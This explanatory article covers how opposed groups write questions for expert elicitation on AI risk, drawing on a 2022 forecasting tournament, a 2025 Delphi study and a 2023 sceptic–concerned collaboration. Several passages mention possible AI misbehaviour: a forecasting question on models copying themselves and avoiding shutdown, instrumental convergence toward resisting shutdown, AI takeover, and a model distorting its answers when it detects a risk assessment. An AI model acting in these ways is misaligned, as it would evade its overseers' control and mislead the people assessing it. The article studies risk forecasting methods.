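# Joint question-writing by opposed groups in expert elicitation on AI risk

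## What joint question-writing is and why the choice of question matters

In joint question-writing, people with opposed views together choose and word the questions that experts will answer. It is a form of expert elicitation, the formal practice of collecting experts' judgements, usually as probabilities, and combining them. The main cases that concern AI risk date from 2022 to 2026. In the central one, from 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together a group that doubted AI would cause a catastrophe and a group that feared it might. There are no data on how often such catastrophes happen, so these disputes rely on experts' estimates, which depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

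Before anyone can put a probability on the claim that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, somebody has to operationalise it, which means turning it into a question with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative did this for a panel of 272 experts and published the results in June 2026. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to do that much harm by 2030. The same article mentions an earlier tournament in which the figure for human extinction from AI this century was about 3%. A person worried about AI would want the MIT wording and a sceptic would want the extinction wording, and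 both would have good reason. A run of cyberattacks that killed nobody could meet the MIT definition through financial losses alone, and a sceptic can call that quite likely without changing their view on extinction.

Different people gave those two sets of answers at different times, so wording can't explain the whole difference. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), isolates the effect of wording better because it put two versions of much the same question to different respondents. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and in aggregate gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other group estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and gave a 50% chance by 2116. These dates should be close together, since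 occupations are more or less bundles of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, though they note that only the occupations version followed questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. The gap remained in the next round, which researchers answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives that round's dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

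Explicit instructions alone don't fix this. Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If reviewers can overlook the instruction, respondents can too, and Grace and colleagues raise that possibility themselves.

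In their extinction questions, the median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome. The second number is higher even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

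For these reasons, it is worth distinguishing writing questions from answering them and judging the outcome. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote the questions and the researchers answered them, and nobody now alive is likely to judge the outcome for a date like 2116. In joint question-writing, the opposed camps write the questions. They may also answer them, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration. It is better for somebody else to judge the outcome, since each camp has a stake in how borderline cases are decided.

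### Rigour against relevance

The camps' underlying disagreement is usually about a distant event. In the 2023 collaboration, this *ultimate question*, or U, was whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. An answer in 2100 would come too late to inform policy decisions now, so the participants look for cruxes. A crux, C, is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's probability for U. To test whether a question is a crux, a participant forecasts the probability of U if the answer to C is yes, written P(U|C), and the probability of U if the answer is no. If the two probabilities are the same, C is not a crux for that person.

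Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to settle rigorously, and it is debatable how much questions that settle quickly bear on the long-run risk. They recommend using some of each kind and propose two ways to narrow the gap between them.

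One way to get early feedback on a distant outcome is to build clusters of early-warning indicators. Each indicator has to resolve cleanly and soon, and each should have its own link to the outcome, so that they don't all measure the same thing. Another is a technique Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring. The organisers split highly accurate forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Feedback then arrives within days, even on a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues concede that the two teams can agree and both be wrong. In a dispute between camps, team membership is also a concern, because sceptics who predict other sceptics' forecasts will score well by staying sceptical.

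They suggest choosing questions with conditional trees, which are chains of events in which each answer shifts the odds of the next. Their AI example begins with whether AI systems score above 70% on APPS, a test of programming skill, by 2030. The illustrative chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% on one branch and 10% on the other, and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20% across the four ends of the tree. They contrast this with a useless tree that begins with whether the Red Sox win the World Series, where the growth estimate is 15% either way.

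To compare candidate questions before any of them resolve, a panel of superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) fills in the tree, and the organisers compute an "Evidence Ratio". In the notation above, and leaving out a small constant, it is

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(U|C) − mean P(U|not C)| ÷ average spread of the forecasts within each branch.

A question scores well if its answer moves the average forecast a lot and if forecasters agree with one another once they know the answer. The second condition can lower the score of questions that are useful for understanding a dispute between camps. Suppose half the panel would forecast 50% if C happened and 10% if it didn't, while the other half would forecast 1% either way. The average moves by 20 points, but the forecasts are so spread out that the ratio of movement to spread is only about 1.4. A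 question that moved everybody by the same 20 points would score far higher, even though the first question is the one that locates the disagreement. It is therefore worth scoring separately how far a question would move one person and how far it would change the gap between two.

### Designing the test with an opponent

The idea that opponents should agree on a test before they see the result comes from psychology, where it is called *adversarial collaboration*. In 1988 Latham, Erez and Locke published four experiments that Latham and Erez, who disagreed about goal setting, had designed together with Locke as mediator. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Erez held that people commit more to a goal and perform better when they have taken part in setting it, while Latham held that participation makes no substantial difference.

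Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, and four months later apologised to the three predecessors in an *Erratum* (2001). The original article set out a protocol that runs roughly as follows. A scholar who wants to write a critique proposes joint research instead, and the two sides may ask a trusted colleague to serve as arbiter. They design a first study together. Before it runs, each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can later misremember it. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will settle nothing, and each may propose one more. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other withdraws. The two sides write up the results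 jointly, with separate discussions of fixed length where they still disagree.

They tried it on a dispute about the wording of a question. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman with a past in social activism. In earlier studies, most people had judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people judged by resemblance to a stereotype, even when the experimenter asked how many women out of 100 fit the description. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was the cause. It can add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", and a reader who took "bank tellers and feminists" that way would not be making a mistake. He proposed "bank tellers and are feminists" as an unambiguous phrase. Kahneman accepted it and predicted that people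 would still make the error. Mellers collected the data, asking separate groups of students for each estimate.

| Experiment | Proposed by | "bank tellers" | with "and" | with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one unrelated item alongside | both | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no unrelated items | Hertwig | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five unrelated items, ranked first | Kahneman | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

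(Average estimates out of 100.)

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. The presence of unrelated items on the page decided the outcome, though neither man had thought these were part of their dispute. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one factor among several. Kahneman conceded that people override the stereotype under some conditions, and called the second result a complete surprise. They still disagreed about why it happened. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one later attempt, by Chandrashekar and colleagues in 2021, which had mixed results and found no support for the ambiguity account.

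An adversarial collaboration can also fail before it reaches a test. Karger and colleagues mention one that Tetlock attempted in 2013 with Nassim Taleb, the writer on extreme events. By Tetlock's account, it collapsed partly because he did not accept Taleb's "anti-fragility", the idea of making institutions robust to shocks, as a viable alternative to estimating probabilities. Two people can't write a question together if they don't agree that the answer should be a probability.

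The 2001 protocol also requires an experiment, but no experiment will settle whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) offer a template for disputes that experiments can't settle. One party advocates a theory and the other criticizes it, with a neutral mediator if they want one.

1. They identify the theory's weak points together and agree on what evidence or argument would be enough to shift their views.
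2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory in his own words and practises defending it. The advocate supervises and corrects him.
3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate checks that none of them rests on a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate replies using only what the theory already contains. They repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as they need to.
5. They stop when one of them concedes something. Either the critic grants that the theory survives unrevised, thanks to an argument that is new and not obvious, or the advocate grants that the theory needs new resources or revision.

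Both parties agree in advance that step 5 is the condition for success. It doesn't require the advocate to abandon the theory or the critic to stop doubting it. If the advocate can answer every objection with arguments already in print, the collaboration has failed and there is nothing to publish.

The template has a limited track record. McQueen and Müller drew it from two of their own projects, on theories in the foundations of physics, and swapped roles between them. Nobody outside the dispute decides whether an argument is new enough to count. But the second step has no counterpart in the 2001 protocol, and it seems the most useful part to adopt for AI risk, where each camp tends to think the other has not understood it. A critic who has had to state the opposing case to the satisfaction of someone who holds it should at least write better questions about it.

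### What it means to read evidence the same way

Whether two camps interpret the answer to an agreed question the same way is separate from whether it brings their views closer together. The likelihood ratio distinguishes between these. It measures how much more probable evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a warning sign would appear in 60% of the futures that end in an AI catastrophe and in 20% of those that don't, the ratio is 3. To update, a person converts their probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

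Suppose two people both apply that ratio of 3. One starts at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplied by 3, these become 1 to 1, or 50%. The other starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to 3 to 99, which is about 2.9%. They interpret the evidence identically, but the gap between them grows from 24 percentage points to about 47. The first person's odds are 33 times the second's both before and after the news, so their disagreement comes entirely from where they started.

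Conditional forecasts reveal these ratios before anything happens. Someone who gives a probability of 25% today and 50% if C occurs implies a ratio of 3 for C. Karger and colleagues add that a good question needs both a ratio well away from 1 and an event with a real chance of happening. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would be strong evidence about the risk of nuclear extinction but is very unlikely, while a naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would be weak evidence. Rounding can also distort the ratios of sceptics, whose probabilities are low. A move from 1% to 2% implies a ratio of about 2, and one from 1% to 3% a ratio of about 3, so a difference in rounding can look like a difference in how people read the evidence.

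The gap can also shrink when the two people read the evidence in opposite ways. If the person at 25% takes the same event as reassuring, with a ratio of one third, he drops to 10%. The person at 1% still takes it as a warning and rises to 2.9%. The gap falls from 24 points to about 7, so a narrowing gap doesn't by itself show that they agree on what the evidence means.

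## Panels that answer questions written by the organisers

In most expert elicitation on AI risk, the organisers write the questions and the experts only answer them. Everybody gets the same questions, so the organisers can combine the answers, and neither camp can slant the wording. But the organisers may not ask about the thing people disagree about, and an expert who thinks a question is badly put can do little but answer it. Two large exercises, a forecasting tournament in 2022 and a Delphi study in 2025, had this problem even though participants had months to consider each other's reasoning. A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses.

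### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts came from various fields relevant to existential risk, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 30 of them specialised in AI. The institute grouped participants by their expertise rather than their views on AI.

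Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the organisers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written reasons. They wanted participants to persuade one another with arguments that improved each other's forecasts.

Organisers cannot easily reward accurate forecasts of whether humanity will survive until 2100. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and forecasters who predicted survival would have to wait 78 years for theirs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, most of the prize money therefore went to persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what other people would forecast.

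Those guesses are the basis of reciprocal scoring, which the organisers used for questions about years after 2030. Each participant in the tournament gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, whereas Karger and colleagues had proposed using two teams. Suppose someone puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, and predicts 4% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The real medians were 3% and 0.38%, so she has done fairly well, and her own 5% doesn't lower her score. The hope is that someone who can predict how careful people will answer a question also reasons well about it herself.

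Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true of long-range ones. This matters because in both groups, participants with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This may be only weak support for scepticism about the risk, because the superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their friends would say. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well, so if these scores measure how well people understand the other side, the experts had more to learn about the other group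 than the superforecasters did.

### What the two groups disagreed about

These were the median forecasts for AI when the tournament closed:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

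(Catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years. Extinction means a human population below 5,000.)

Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion, had not brought the groups into agreement. The experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. The 2030 ratio rests on very small numbers, and I doubt anyone can reliably tell one chance in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

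The definition of the outcome also affects which arguments apply. One sceptical argument in the teams' summaries was that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to devote the large resources needed to kill them. This is a good argument against the population falling below 5,000, but it has little bearing on whether 10% of people die.

The groups mostly agreed on another question. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, where the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in the later survey. If the organisers had asked only about the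 extra $10,000, they would have reported that superforecasters and experts had the same top priority.

The main tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, so it couldn't show which events would change people's minds. The later survey included a few. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about what happens once AGI exists, and less about whether it arrives. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 AI experts answered and the survey left out the tournament's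 definition of extinction.

The organisers kept a question about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried that it might spread dangerous knowledge. Participants could argue for any answer, but they couldn't replace a question with a more useful one. In its 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute had participants look for better questions themselves, and 22 people worked together to find near-term cruxes.

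### How the short-range forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These included questions on four AI benchmarks, and progress on all four was faster than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
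|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but more wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Four AI results are too few to show whether the AI experts had real insight or just the usual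 optimism of specialists.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. They also agree on some questions that are still open. For example, both expect about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple forecasts that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk.

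The results so far don't show which group to trust about 2100, perhaps partly because of the questions the organisers asked. A surprising score on a mathematics test should change someone's estimate of the chance of extinction only if they already thought the two were connected, and the organisers didn't choose the tests by asking participants whether they thought so.

One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The question should be easy to settle, since it depends on what one man says, but sceptics have little reason to accept him as the judge of whether AGI exists. If they had helped to write the question, they would probably have asked for somebody else.

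### The Delphi study of 2025

The 272 experts whose estimates IDM reported took part in a Delphi study, which had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who describe the study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took their list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. This database sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, ranging from fraud and toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each category.

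For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor experts on numbers that meant little to them. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They chose five years because experts could still draw on visible trends over that period, while leaving enough time for a jump in what AI can do.

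Between rounds, the experts saw the distribution of everyone's answers and read anonymous comments, some with AI-written summaries. They could then change any of their ratings, but not the categories, the levels of harm or the scenarios. The survey pre-filled their earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged them to leave those answers unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

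Under business as usual, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance, and the concentration of power 18%. With pragmatic mitigations, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11% respectively, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. They thought AI users and the wider public were the most exposed, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

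In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%. The Delphi study's estimate three years later was 60 times as high, but this doesn't show that experts' concern rose by that much, because the studies defined catastrophe differently. The tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's required a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting.

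### What a fixed list decides in advance

The top level of harm covers both "more than a million deaths" and an existential threat to humanity. A sceptic who sees a 20% chance that AI-assisted crime will cost $150 billion would therefore give the same answer as a concerned expert who sees a 20% chance of human extinction. The study can't show this disagreement, which matters most in the debate about AI catastrophe, however many rounds it runs.

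The number of risks above 10% also depends on how the list divides them. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If they had merged those two categories, the headline result would have been 17 risks out of 23. They add that small changes to the levels of harm could move some risks across the 10% line. After a trial run, they themselves raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A loss of $50 billion then fell between "severe" and "catastrophic".

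Some of the risk labels contain disputed claims. One risk is called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and several experts objected in their comments that AI has no goals of its own. One wrote that the harm comes from human values built into the model. If these experts gave the risk a low rating, they would look like people who accept the description but think the danger is small. Two opposed groups writing the question together would probably have noticed this problem.

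The clearest failure concerned the welfare of AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale included harm to an AI, so the organisers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. The experts found this difficult and gave the risk low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts and warned readers not to conclude that the panel thought it unimportant.

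A separate question let every expert pick up to three risks that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale may miss what bothers them about overreliance.

People outside the research team had some influence on the design. Six experts from AI research, policy and industry tried out the survey while explaining their thinking aloud, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study, reviewed the plan. Trying out a survey is a good way to find confusing questions, but it doesn't give two camps a chance to say which questions would settle their argument.

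A fixed list has one large advantage over joint writing, which is breadth. People who argue about extinction would be unlikely to write questions about fraud, privacy or environmental damage, and the Delphi study covers all of these on one scale. It also showed that the experts remained most sharply divided over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and had particular trouble agreeing about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and they suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step.

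### Repeated panels and simulated experts

The choice of question has longer-lasting effects when organisers survey the same experts repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute announced such a project, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, alongside the tournament's accuracy results. In the announcement, the institute describes it only as a panel of expert predictions about AI progress, and doesn't explain how it chooses the questions or whether people with opposed views help write them. The panel therefore can't yet count as a case of joint question-writing. To track how opinion changes, organisers have to keep the wording the same, which preserves any faults in it. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the odd gap between tasks and occupations reappeared in the next round.

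Organisers who build quantitative models of AI risk fix even more in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about such models. Modellers typically break a danger such as a cyberattack into steps and ask experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at each one. They have to choose the steps before the experts give estimates, and the steps are hard to change later. Most models also treat the steps as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds 25% of the time when they are independent and 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. An expert who is asked about each step separately has no way to point out that the steps are linked.

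Jackson and colleagues regard elicitation as partly a substitute for better measurement. Tests of AI systems usually take place in simplified conditions, but risk modellers need to know what happens when real attackers adapt to real defences, so they ask experts to fill the gap. But experts also struggle to give informed answers without data, and few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Superforecasters might replace some experts, but the workshop did not settle whether a generalist can estimate how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack.

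Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which would be cheaper than human panels and easier to repeat. Jackson and colleagues cite promising work in which the models' estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known answers. They also cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models favoured well-documented subjects and disagreed with one another. Another study, by Quarks and colleagues, obtained coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risk, but nobody has shown that these are accurate. The method may also be circular, because the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give distorted answers.

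Agreement with human experts is also a weak test of a language model when the humans disagree. A model that put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% would match the tournament's AI experts, and one that put it at 0.38% would match the superforecasters. Jackson and colleagues report that telling a model to answer as an expert improved its output, but in a dispute like this one the organisers would first have to decide which kind of expert it should imitate.

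## The 2023 collaboration between AI-risk sceptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried the kind of adversarial collaboration that Saeri and colleagues recommend. Its 2022 tournament had left superforecasters and AI experts far apart. Some readers of the results thought this was because the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. So in April and May 2023 the institute had 22 people from the two camps spend eight weeks arguing with each other and looking for near-term cruxes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

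### Recruitment, reading and calls

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The institute's staff picked people who had given good written reasons and seemed easy to work with. For the concerned group, the staff looked for people they expected to put that chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the eleven they chose also had strong public forecasting records.

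Staff first asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of the sceptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention any equivalent sceptical reading for the concerned group.

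Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where participants also posted their forecasts and reasons. Moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp. Each person summarised the other's view, and then the pair tried to think of cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and left a few pairs to talk alone. Most of the 121 possible pairs never spoke one to one, and a typical participant probably met about four of the eleven people on the other side.

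### From 250 ideas to four questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Staff also considered some that AI experts had proposed in a separate project on conditional trees. Every two weeks, staff picked about eleven of the most promising ideas, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everybody for a "flash" forecast, meant to take about ten minutes. This produced 33 questions. Staff then wrote more rigorous versions of the best ones and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

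Four questions got this longer treatment. One asked whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, and another whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by then. The third asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The fourth asked whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. This last question seems to have come from staff rather than from the participants' search, because it has no ten-minute version and staff had asked about rapid growth at the beginning.

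The writing was therefore only partly joint. Participants proposed and debated ideas, but staff decided which ones to keep and how to word them. This was practical, because 22 people who disagree could easily spend two weeks wording a single question. It also meant that participants objected to the wording while they were already forecasting. One member of the concerned group, listed in the results under the alias Wesley, complained about a question on whether researchers had shown AI systems adopting certain goals. Wesley wrote that the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast".

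Sceptics had a similar complaint about the METR question. Blake pointed out that testers might get a model to do these things under artificial conditions, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing them unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the discussion site LessWrong was confused by the wording, and thought one version of the requirement to avoid shutdown was much harder than the others. If the two camps had written the criteria together, they would have had to deal with these objections first.

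The camps had some influence over who would judge the answers. If it is unclear whether the government has adopted enough of the policies, a panel of experienced forecasters will decide, with each side recommending an equal number of them. But one of the ten-minute questions was whether there would be a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human goals, and experts chosen by the concerned group would decide that. A sceptic who distrusts those experts would learn little from their verdict.

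### How far the forecasts moved

Staff had written the ultimate question themselves before the search for cruxes began. A collapse short of extinction counted only if it began before 2100 and kept annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

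| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed from 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose very slightly, while their mean fell. The two groups' final forecasts nearly overlapped, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

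Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Their forecasts fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, which accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean. The first two were reacting to the news. The third had been thinking harder about what regulation societies would adopt. Sceptics kept arguing that people would react to danger, so the discussions may have contributed to this change.

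Another concerned participant had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that didn't meet the definition, which doesn't necessarily mean they had become more optimistic. The sixth gave no reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after becoming worried about a period when AIs are gaining control over humans but are not yet clearly superior. Another raised the forecast after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came much later, then lowered it while preparing for a call, having worked out that such a small world economy would mean the deaths of at least 85% of people. A third lowered the forecast partly because new regulation looked likely, which also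 reassured some of the concerned experts.

After a call, one sceptic who had started at 0.000001% noticed an inconsistency in their forecast. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But a forecaster who expects their probability to rise on average should raise it now, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten. The new figure was still tiny, but the case shows how looking for cruxes can improve a forecast even if neither side persuades the other.

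Changing the definition of the outcome didn't remove the disagreement either. When staff asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics think this is more likely than an existential catastrophe, perhaps because people in remote places might survive, but most of the gap remains even when the definition allows for survivors.

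### Whether each side understood the other

In a survey at the end, staff asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

The concerned participants did fairly well at stating the sceptics' case. Both groups said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that humans have ways of controlling dangerous technology. The sceptics could explain that past trends are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, that progress has been fast, that alignment is hard, and that competition may make developers careless. They also knew about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources and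 avoid being shut down. Blake wrote in the voice of the concerned camp, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. They call their evidence moderate in the summary and strong in the conclusion, and moderate seems more accurate. Staff judged for themselves how well the lists matched. They didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them, although some volunteered that it hadn't. Of the eleven sceptics, seven said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. These ratings are some evidence of how well people got along, but participants could be satisfied with opponents who had misunderstood them.

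A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed an omission in the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case that may be important. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive, and the sceptics left this out. Teshi, a concerned participant, had described the same difference during the project. In this description, sceptics tend to assume that things go well by default and multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to disaster, while concerned people tend to assume that things go badly by default and multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to safety. With four steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 6% chance of disaster and the second gives 94%.

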